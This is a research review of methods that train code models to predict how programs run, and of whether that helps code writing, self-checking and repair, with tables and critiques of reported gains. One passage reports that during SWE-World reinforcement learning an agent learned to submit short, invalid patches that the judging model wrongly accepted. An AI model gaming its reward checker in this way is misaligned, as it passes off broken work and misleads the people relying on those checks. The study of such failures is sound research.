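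Three ablations test parts of the design more directly. In the first and most relevant, the model predicted only outputs instead of the values of individual variables, and it did worse on all the tasks. This suggests that predicting the values adds something beyond practice at predicting outputs. In the second, the exercises included programs that had passed their tests. These were too easy for the model, which earned high rewards on the exercises but improved less. In the third, Jiang and colleagues prepared all the exercises before training instead of using the model's latest mistakes, and the model again did worse.

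The CodeRL+ paper also trained probes to read variables' final values from the model's internal vectors, using programs that the models had written for HumanEval. The probes made smaller errors on the CodeRL+ model than on the base or GRPO models, at every layer. But each model wrote its own programs, so the probes were predicting different variables for each model. The training and test data also shared problems, with different inputs, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the problem and guessing a typical value. The paper had no control like Jin and Rinard's to check whether the probe was working out the values itself.

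One more example shows the kind of mistake that Jiang and colleagues hope to prevent. The task is to count the 2×2 blocks in a grid that contain a given number of black cells. A cell in row x can belong only to blocks whose top row is x − 1 or x. The GRPO model wrote this loop:

```
for i in range(max(0, x-1), min(m-1, x+1) + 1):
```

With m = 5 rows and x = 2, `i` takes the values 1, 2 and 3. If `i` is the top row of the block, the last pass counts a block that doesn't contain the cell. The CodeRL+ model set the loop limits correctly. A programmer who traced one cell through the loop would notice the extra pass, so this is a plausible case of transfer. However, the researchers chose the example to illustrate their point.

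### Questions about individual steps

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, separate the two skills. Their model first learns to predict execution and then practises writing code.

For the first stage, another language model wrote short Python programs built around each of Python's built-in types and methods, some with nested loops and conditions. The researchers kept only those whose output the base model predicted correctly at most three times in ten. They then recorded a trace of each program and turned it into two kinds of question:

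- What are the value and type of this variable after this line runs for the kth time?
- Which line runs next after this line runs for the kth time?

For the Collatz function with n = 6, one question could be what value n has after line 5 runs for the second time. The answer is the integer 5. Another could be which line runs next after line 8 runs for the first time, and the answer is `while n != 1:`.

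The reward combines the final output with these questions:

R = 2 · [(1 − α) · R_output + α · R_questions]

R_output is 1 if the output is right and 0 otherwise, and R_questions is the share of questions answered correctly. With α = 0.5, the reward is the sum of the two. A model that gets the output and six of eight questions right receives a reward of 1.75. Setting α to 0.25 or 0.75 made almost no difference to the results.

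Tang and colleagues compared this with a model that had the same fine-tuning and the same number of RL examples, but got rewards only for final answers. They also tried scoring just one kind of question at a time:

| Test | Final answers only | Next line only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval-O | 83.5% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| CRUXEval-I | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| REval state | 67.2% | 68.8% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
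| REval path | 51.4% | 74.7% | 54.6% | 73.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from REval's state and path tasks, which are almost the same as the training questions. Across the other five tests of code reasoning, the average score rose only from 83.1% to 83.6%. Still, the 73.0% score on the path task is an advance, because it is higher than that of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a much larger model.

The two middle columns show that each reward mainly improved the skill it targeted. Rewarding variable values raised the state score by 8.5 points and the path score by 3.2, while rewarding the next line raised the path score by 23.3 points and the state score by 1.6. Because rewarding variable values didn't make the model much better at working out which line comes next, its small effect on writing whole programs isn't surprising.

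In one example from the paper, a nested loop compares every pair of numbers in a list, and the condition `if idx != idx2` stops a number being compared with itself. The models were asked what value a variable gets the first time a certain line runs. The model trained on final answers ignored the condition and compared 1.0 with itself, while the model trained on questions skipped that comparison and correctly used 1.0 and 2.0.

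### How much did ExecVerify improve code writing?

In the second stage, the models practised on programming problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. These are their average scores on nine tests, including HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.0% |
| Unit-test RL alone | 53.9% |
| Final-answer RL, then unit-test RL | 54.6% |
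| Fine-tuning, final-answer RL, then unit-test RL | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning, RL with questions, then unit-test RL | 57.1% |

Tang and colleagues report a gain of up to 5.9%, and at one point call it 5.9 points. It's the relative difference between 53.9 and 57.1, which is 3.2 points. (The nine scores behind the 53.9 actually average 53.5, so the gain should be 3.6 points.)

But the model trained with unit-test RL alone did not go through the first stage. It had neither the fine-tuning on 30,000 examples with reasoning from a stronger model nor the RL on 30,000 execution examples. The model that scored 54.9% had both kinds of training, so the fair estimate of what the questions added is 2.2 points.

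Seven of the nine scores were higher than in that row, and two were lower. The largest gains were on LiveCodeBench, with 5.0 points on easy problems, 4.0 on medium ones and 2.0 on hard ones. HumanEval fell by 0.6 points and the full BigCodeBench by 0.2. Some of the nine tests overlap, such as HumanEval and HumanEval+, so together they provide less evidence than nine separate tests would. As with CodeRL+, each version was trained once.

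The paper's example of transfer is also less convincing than it looks. The task is to count substrings in which at least one character appears k times or more. The model trained on final answers required every character to appear that often, while the ExecVerify model wrote the correct condition. The first model's mistake was in interpreting the problem, and a model could make that mistake even if it traced its own program perfectly.

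### Right answers from wrong states

*CodeReasoner* uses the simplest reward, 2 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong or overlong one. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) also rewards only the final output, with +1 or −1, to prepare a model to check its own programs. Rewarding only the final answer can reward a model for getting it right by accident.

While developing StepCodeReasoner, Wang and colleagues measured how often that might happen. On CRUXEval-O, they calculated each model's step accuracy, which is the share of the added print statements whose values it predicted correctly.

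| Model | Step accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner 7B | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then final-answer RL | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner 7B | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The two columns measure different things, but together they limit how many of the values leading to correct answers could have been right. If every program has the same number of printed values, CodeReasoner's step accuracy on the problems it got right would be at most 63.5 / 85.6, or 74%, and it would be that high only if every value was wrong on the problems it got wrong. So at least a quarter of the values leading to its correct answers would be wrong. For StepCodeReasoner, the same calculation gives at least 12%.

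Some of CodeReasoner's errors may be mistakes in format, because it was never trained to predict printed values. But the model in the second row was fine-tuned on printed values, and its step accuracy was hardly better.

In one of the paper's worked examples, a program changes the case of several strings and joins them together. Python's `capitalize` turns `XsdlqJCj` into `Xsdlqjcj`, but the model writes `XsdlqjcJ`, with a capital J at the end. It makes a second mistake with another string and copies both mistakes into the value that the program is about to return. It then gives the correct final answer, which contradicts the value it has just written. If the reward depended only on the final answer, this trace would earn as much as a fully correct one.

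StepCodeReasoner gives a reward of 1 for each correct printed value and 0 for each wrong one, and it rewards the final answer separately. In the worked examples, the printed values together count as much as the final answer, so a response with three of six printed values right and a correct final answer scores about 1.5 out of 2.

Unlike the other two methods, StepCodeReasoner keeps these rewards separate. GRPO normally compares whole attempts, but here it compares the attempts at each printed value. There is also a bonus for correct values that come before other correct values:

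bonus_i = r_i · (1 + average of the later r_j)

If the first of four values is right and so are two of the other three, its bonus is 1 + 2/3, or 1.67. If the first value is wrong, its bonus is 0. The bonus has a weight of 0.3 in the total. It is meant to favour steps that make later steps possible, but it doesn't check whether the later values depend on the earlier one. In a program that handles several unrelated strings, each correct string would still increase the bonus for the correct ones before it.

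Rewarding the steps produced higher REval scores than the same fine-tuning followed by final-answer RL. The state score was 82.3% rather than 69.1%, and the path score was 63.1% rather than 53.2%. The gain in final accuracy on CRUXEval-O is less certain, because the paper reports the comparison model's accuracy as 84.5% in one table and 88.0% in another.

The benefit also depends on having the print statements at test time. Without them, StepCodeReasoner does slightly worse than CodeReasoner, which got rewards only for final answers. The gap is 1.2 points on CRUXEval and 0.7 on LiveCodeBench's input and output prediction. StepCodeReasoner may therefore have mainly learned to use printed checkpoints when it has them.

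Its evidence for better code writing is the weakest of the three:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (base model) | 88.4% | 83.5% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| CodeReasoner 7B | 87.6% | 82.4% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| StepCodeReasoner 7B | 90.1% | 85.0% | 19.4% | 64.8% |

Wang and colleagues report a 3.5% improvement over CodeReasoner, but CodeReasoner is slightly worse than the base model. The gain over the base model is 1.4 points, including three more problems solved on HumanEval, and is well within sampling error. They also didn't test how well a model writes code when it has the same fine-tuning but is rewarded only for final answers, so even if the gain is real, it might not come from rewarding the steps.

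### What did the rewards cover inside loops?

CodeRL+ checks only the last value of each variable because the number of states grows with every pass through a loop. Jiang and colleagues argue that the last values still reflect the path the program took.

How well this reward works depends on the loop. In the Collatz function, `n` is always 1 at the end, so a model can earn half of the reward without following the loop. The final value of `steps` is the return value, so predicting it tests nothing beyond output prediction. The NAND program is a better case, because the model would have to give the final values of `zeros` and `ones` as well as `ans`. But if one of them is wrong after a loop of a hundred passes, the reward doesn't show which pass the model got wrong, just as a failed test of a whole program doesn't show where the error is.

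CodeRL+ also uses only simple types such as numbers and strings, so it leaves out lists and dictionaries, including the changing lists that cause CWM trouble.

StepCodeReasoner has no print statements inside loops and prints the affected variables after the loop ends. Its check on loops is therefore much the same as CodeRL+'s. The ten-line limit also applied in training, where programs had about four printed lines on average.

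ExecVerify is the only one of the three with questions about particular passes through a loop. In the paper's sample prompt, a loop goes through the characters of a string, and four of the five questions about individual steps concern lines inside the loop. One question is which line runs after the third execution of `if char.isalpha():`.

The paper doesn't report what share of the questions fall inside loops. The programs have 0.85 loops on average, counting list comprehensions, and about a fifth have no loops or conditions. Each program comes with an average of 7.8 questions, 4.6 about values and 3.2 about the next line. The questions are sampled at random from the whole trace, so a program with a long loop would get most of its questions from inside that loop. But the average is below the limit of ten questions per program because many traces were too short to supply ten, so most of the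 loops ExecVerify was trained on were probably short.

Long traces wouldn't have fitted anyway, because ExecVerify and StepCodeReasoner limited responses to 4,096 tokens during RL, and CodeRL+ limited them to 8,192. At 20 tokens per line, a trace of the 447-line Collatz run from 27 needs about 8,900 tokens. Describing each pass through the loop in 25 tokens would take only 2,800, so a model could have followed a loop of this length in its own words. However, none of the three papers tests loops this long.

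### Do the gains hold on other models?

All three papers rely mainly on one model from 2024, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues also tested Llama and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tang and colleagues also found improvements on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3 8B, so the effect isn't limited to a single model.

CodeRL+ is the only one of the three methods that other teams in this report have tested. Kumar and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own method, as did Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *CoRe-Code*, which trains one model to plan a program and another to write it. The table compares CodeRL+ with GRPO in all three papers. Each paper averages over different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

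| Paper | Model | GRPO | CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 42.1% |
| Kumar and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 73.2% | 74.5% |
| Dou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Dou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.4% | 34.5% |
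| Dou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 43.2% | 41.2% |

The gain Kumar and colleagues found comes entirely from HumanEval, where CodeRL+ solved four more problems than GRPO. The two had the same score on MBPP. In Dou and colleagues' tests, CodeRL+ did worse than GRPO in nine of twelve comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model that Jiang and colleagues also used, CodeRL+ scored 66.9% on MBPP, compared with 73.4% for GRPO and 67.7% for the untrained model.

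These teams were promoting rival methods and had little reason to get the best results from CodeRL+. Jiang and colleagues did have a reason to, although they say they didn't tune their settings. The differences between the papers are about as large as the gain on the main model, so whether CodeRL+ helps seems to depend on training details that nobody has isolated yet.

There is even less evidence for larger models. Jiang and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because each run took about three days on eight A100 processors. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter StepCodeReasoner but published only its scores for predicting execution. The 14-billion-parameter version of CodeReasoner was tested on writing code and scored 88.9% on HumanEval and 84.1% on MBPP. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary model of that size scored higher without this training, with 89.6% and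 86.2%.

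## Can a model check its own code by predicting how it will run?

A model can do this to some extent on programming contest problems. Meta's CWM solved 60.8% of one problem set after ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 63.2% after being trained to predict what its programs would print and revise those that looked wrong, and 65.3% when it could revise using real outputs. Predicting the outputs gave about half the improvement that running the code did.

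### Better drafts or better checking

Learning to predict execution could help a model write better first drafts, but Meta tested for this transfer in an ablation and didn't find it. The model could also use its predictions after drafting, to choose between several programs or to find the mistake in one. This use doesn't depend on transfer, because the model is still predicting execution, as it was trained to do.

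*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, by Gallil Maimon and colleagues, has evidence on both questions. The researchers started with traces of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest solutions. They used another model, Qwen3-32B, to turn each trace into a plain-language explanation that gave each variable's value. They discarded explanations that ended in the wrong output, which left about 80 million for the functions and 115,000 for the contest solutions.

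That filter checks only the final output, so an explanation with wrong intermediate steps can still get through. In one of the paper's samples, the explanation describes a value as growing by 1 on each pass, although it stays at 1.

They then fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models with and without the narrated traces, using the same amount of training:

| Test | 7B without | 7B with | 3B without | 3B with |
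|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval-O | 48.5% | 75.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| CRUXEval-I | 46.9% | 50.5% | 36.1% | 44.5% |
| MBPP | 63.4% | 63.2% | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 65.2% | 65.9% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, writing code | 41.4% | 41.3% | 19.5% | 20.3% |

The pattern is the same as in Meta's ablation. Training on narrated traces improved output prediction by about 30 points and input prediction by a few, but it had no measurable effect on first drafts of code, where no score moved by more than 0.8 points.

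The next stage was reinforcement learning on output prediction, and the narrated traces still helped after it. On contest programs from LiveCodeBench, the 7B model predicted 79.7% of outputs correctly with the traces and 75.7% without them.

### Choosing between several programs

A contest problem usually comes with one to four public tests, each an example input with its expected output. Maimon and colleagues had the model write k programs, predict what each would print on the public tests, and submit the one with the most matches:

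best program = the s that maximises Σ 1[M(s, in_t) = out_t]

Here M(s, in_t) is the output the model predicts for program s on test t, and out_t is the expected output. The model picks at random among tied programs.

Suppose the task is to count Collatz steps, and the public tests are f(8) = 3 and f(6) = 8. With perfect predictions, three candidates would score as follows:

| Program | f(8) | f(6) | Matches |
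|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Starts with `steps = 1` | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Counts only the halvings | 3 | 6 | 1 |

If the model wrongly predicts that the correct program returns 7 for n = 6, that program ties with the halving counter and has an even chance of being chosen.

The paper's results section reports that this rule gained 2 to 8 points over a single attempt, though its introduction says up to 5.5. The rule also beat choosing the shortest response. A gain was possible because models often submit programs that fail the public tests, even though the problem statement includes those tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, CWM passed the public tests on 73.4% of CodeContests problems with one attempt, and on 87.6% with at least one of ten.

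A model needs accurate predictions to choose well between programs, but training it to solve problems as well as predict outputs made its predictions less accurate. CWM correctly predicted 85.0% of the outputs of CodeContests programs when trained only on prediction, and 80.2% when also trained to solve problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 68.4%. Using a separate copy of the 7B model as the checker brought the choices closer to those made with real outputs. A dedicated checker can also check another model's code. CWM correctly predicted 86.1% of the public-test outputs of programs written by Qwen3-32B.

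### Repairing a program

The second method revises one program instead of choosing from many:

1. The model writes a program.
2. In a separate prompt for each public test, it predicts what the program will print. These prompts leave out the problem and the expected output, so the model can't simply copy the right answer.
3. It then sees the problem, the program, and the expected and predicted outputs, and either submits the program or writes a new one.
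4. After a rewrite, it goes back to step 2. It can write up to ten programs, but used 3.33 turns on average.

In the paper's worked example, the task is to decide whether someone can produce a string `t` by typing `s` and pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The program keeps a set of every text that could be on the screen. Its core, slightly simplified, is:

```
states = {''}
for c in s:
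    new = set()
    for state in states:
        new.add(state + c)
        if len(state) > 0:
            new.add(state[:-1])
    states = new
```

For `s = "ababa"` and `t = "ba"`, the answer should be YES, because pressing Backspace on an empty screen does nothing. The program leaves out that case, so its first pass produces only `a` and doesn't keep the empty string. The model predicted NO for every test case, compared these predictions with the expected answers, found the missing case and removed the `if`. It then predicted that the new program would give the right answers, and submitted it.

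During training, the model got real outputs and could revise only once. Predictions replaced them only at test time, so the method still needs programs that run while the model is learning. These are CWM's results on 282 CodeContests problems and 287 from LiveCodeBench:

| Version of CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests, public tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | 49.0% | 57.4% | 60.8% |
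| Ordinary RL | 60.8% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Repair with predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% | 82.5% |
| Repair with real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% | 86.1% |

The gains over ordinary RL are 2.4 and 1.3 points. With one attempt per problem, neither would be distinguishable from chance on sets of this size. Averaging over repeated attempts makes the scores more precise, but the evidence is still modest. The repair loop also uses more computation than the single attempt it is compared with.

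The last column shows that better prediction wouldn't catch every wrong program. Even with real outputs, the model passed the public tests on 86.1% of problems but solved only 65.3%. The rest of the programs that passed the public tests failed the hidden tests, which include edge cases and time limits.

In the repair loop, 57.8% of first drafts were correct, compared with 60.8% from ordinary RL. Revision then fixed 10.4% of all programs and broke 5.0%. So the gain came from better checking. The drafts themselves didn't improve, possibly because the model had less incentive to get the first version right when it could revise it.

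The loop doesn't work without the training. When Maimon and colleagues used it with the official CWM, the score fell by 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-32B's scores fell by 10.6 and 20.1 points. They read the transcripts and found that the models predicted outputs badly and ignored the feedback.

Choosing from ten separate programs also did better than revising one program up to ten times. The researchers suspect that the model keeps patching its first idea when it should try another.

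### A debugger that doesn't run the program

Both methods compare only final outputs. A programmer looking for a bug would also want to see what happened inside the loop, which the neural debuggers of Beck and colleagues predict. A neural debugger doesn't require a working program, so the programmer could set a breakpoint in a function that calls code nobody has written yet.

A neural debugger can run backwards by sampling possible earlier states from the current one, whereas an ordinary reverse debugger replays a recorded run. In the Collatz function, for example, if `n` is 10 at the top of the loop, it could have been 3 or 20 one pass earlier.

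Beck and colleagues tested single jumps on CRUXEval, with no intermediate states written out:

| Jump | 1.8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward to a breakpoint on the return line | 57.7% | 83.2% |
| Forward to the function's return, line not given | 48.0% | 77.9% |
| Backward from the output to an input | 53.6% | 66.5% |

The 32B model started from CWM, which scored 58.1% when predicting only the return step in its original format, so training on jumps added almost 20 points. Accuracy still fell as a jump skipped a larger share of the run, especially for the small model. Both models nearly always predicted the right line, and most of their errors were in variable values.

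That is a problem for debugging, because the wrong value is usually what the programmer is looking for. Beck and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a neural debugger helps a model fix bugs, but they see this as one of the most promising next steps.

### Why not just run the code?

There is little reason to predict how a short Python program will run when a working interpreter is available. The interpreter gives the right output every time. It would finish the Collatz run from 27 in well under a millisecond, while a model tracing the same run step by step would write about 2,800 tokens. Real execution also did at least slightly better than prediction in nearly every comparison by Maimon and colleagues.

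The argument for prediction is that much real software is hard to run. A repository may need particular versions of many packages, and each repository needs its own container. Some programs are slow. Maimon and colleagues mention a machine-learning engineering benchmark on which a run can take nine hours. Unfinished code may not run at all. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because an agent may run tests many thousands of times during training.

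Prediction is least reliable on the programs that need the most computation to run. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes a system called QualityFlow that predicts test results on MBPP with over 98% precision and recall, but those programs take almost no time to execute. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the best model's accuracy fell from 93.0% on short runs to 77.0% on longer ones. If a model predicted each test result with 77% accuracy and its errors were independent, a correct program would appear to pass all of four tests only 35% of the time. Maimon and colleagues name heavy computation, such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms, as the main weakness of their method. They also tested only programs that fit in a single file.

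It's also unclear how much running the code helps a strong agent. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real issues from SWE-bench and told some of them not to run tests. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 1.25 percentage points fewer issues on average under the ban. The 95% interval, based on the paper's counts of issues solved only with or only without the ban, runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 2. For Claude Code, the ban also cut token use by more than half and time by about half.

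One reason is that agents choose their own tests. Among the issues these two agents failed to fix, 81% to 100% of the patches had passed the agents' own checks. Perfect predictions wouldn't have caught those mistakes, because the agents already had the real results and needed to choose better tests.

### Predicting the tests of a whole repository

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the containers with models trained on records of real runs. The agent still searches and edits real files, but when it runs a script or a test, one model predicts the printed output. Another predicts whether the final patch passes.

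An agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real feedback and 60.2% with the best predicted feedback. The model that judged patches was right 77.0% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that about 55% of those patches were correct, so always answering "pass" would have been right about 55% of the time.

The prompts for these simulators also included the correct patch, which a model checking its own code wouldn't have. The agent never saw the patch, but the simulator could compare the agent's work with it. The highest score for an agent trained with these simulators, 68.2%, was reached when the patch-judging model chose among eight attempts, so it doesn't show what an agent could achieve on an issue nobody has solved.

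Using the correct patch is more reasonable during training, when the answer is known. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 5,700 agent sessions with simulated feedback and another on 5,700 with real feedback. The first solved 52.2% of the issues and the second 51.4%, a difference well within sampling error. Reinforcement learning was more fragile. When the patch-judging model judged without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the judging model wrongly accepted.

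The loss of 8.2 points is much larger than the 1.25 points that Lin and colleagues' agents lost with no execution. The agents were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but wrong feedback may do more harm than none. The repair loop's poor results in untrained models fit this explanation.

A more cautious use is to choose which patches to test based on the model's predictions. *World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* does this with CWM on 12,847 changes that made Python code faster. This reduced the resources used to run tests by 72.1%, and CWM's predictions agreed with the real results 91.7% of the time. The paper still recommends running real tests on the selected patches, since 4.9% of CWM's positive predictions were false.

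A model can also judge a patch by reading the repository and reasoning about the code. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. The model sometimes assumes what a function does without tracing it, and sometimes notices a difference between two patches but wrongly decides that it won't affect the tests.

### Do real traces help with repair?

A predicted trace is unlikely to help a model fix its program if a real one doesn't. Several studies have tested whether real traces help by putting them in the prompt.

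In principle, a trace tells a model more about a bug than a test result does. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, express this as

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where L is the faulty line, b is the pass-or-fail verdict, y is the program's output and τ is its trace. I(L; b) measures how much the verdict reduces the uncertainty about L, and the other terms do the same for the output and the trace. For the Collatz function that starts with `steps = 1`, the verdict for n = 6 shows only that something is wrong. The output, 9 instead of 8, suggests an extra count, and the trace shows that the count was already 1 before the loop began. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a model can use the extra information, particularly in a long trace.

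Early results were mixed. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of buggy programs. Adding a real trace to the failing test clearly helped in only two of the six combinations of model and program set, both with GPT-4. On two of the three sets, failed repairs tended to involve longer traces. Asking the models to trace the program themselves gave the lowest share of correct fixes in five of the six combinations. Both models are old, and GPT-4 wrote a fully correct trace for only 15% of programs in the largest test of that skill.

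Adnan and Kuhn compared repairing a program with writing new ones from scratch, a comparison that many repair studies leave out. They took problems that Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve after five rounds of ordinary repair and gave the models six more calls on each. In one condition, the model wrote a new program and revised it using the values from a real run, written beside each line. In the other, it wrote six new programs without feedback.

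| Benchmark | Unsolved problems | Solved with a trace | Solved with new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 (29.5%) | 227 (22.4%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 (52.5%) | 20 (50.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 (4.9%) | 29 (6.5%) |

The abstract gives 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, which doesn't match the counts. With traces, the models resubmitted the same program unchanged in 8% of BigCodeBench attempts instead of 28%. On LiveCodeBench, traces didn't help even when the model could see the failing test. Adnan and Kuhn think that contest programs more often fail because the whole approach is wrong, and that a trace of a wrong algorithm only shows it working as intended. They didn't label the causes of the failures, so this remains a hypothesis.

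It would explain why Maimon and colleagues, who also worked on contest problems, gained more from choosing among ten programs than from revising one. It also suggests that predicted traces would help more on code like BigCodeBench's, where real traces helped, than on contest problems, where researchers have mostly tested prediction.

The newest models may need less help of either kind. In October 2026, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues put single-line bugs into 144 short LeetCode solutions for *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 found 98.2% to 99.9% of the bugs from the problem description and the code alone. They found 96.7% to 99.9% when the researchers rewrote the programs to look unfamiliar.

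Encouraging the models to use a real debugger on the rewritten programs added 2.1 points for Luna 6, 1.3 for Qwen 3.8 and nothing for Sol 6.1. It also multiplied token use by 15 to 27. When the debugger was optional, the models opened it in at most 6.2% of sessions. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually ran a short test script instead, while Luna 6 mostly answered from the code alone. The programs were short and the models were told that each contained exactly one bug, so the results are weak evidence about debugging a large repository.
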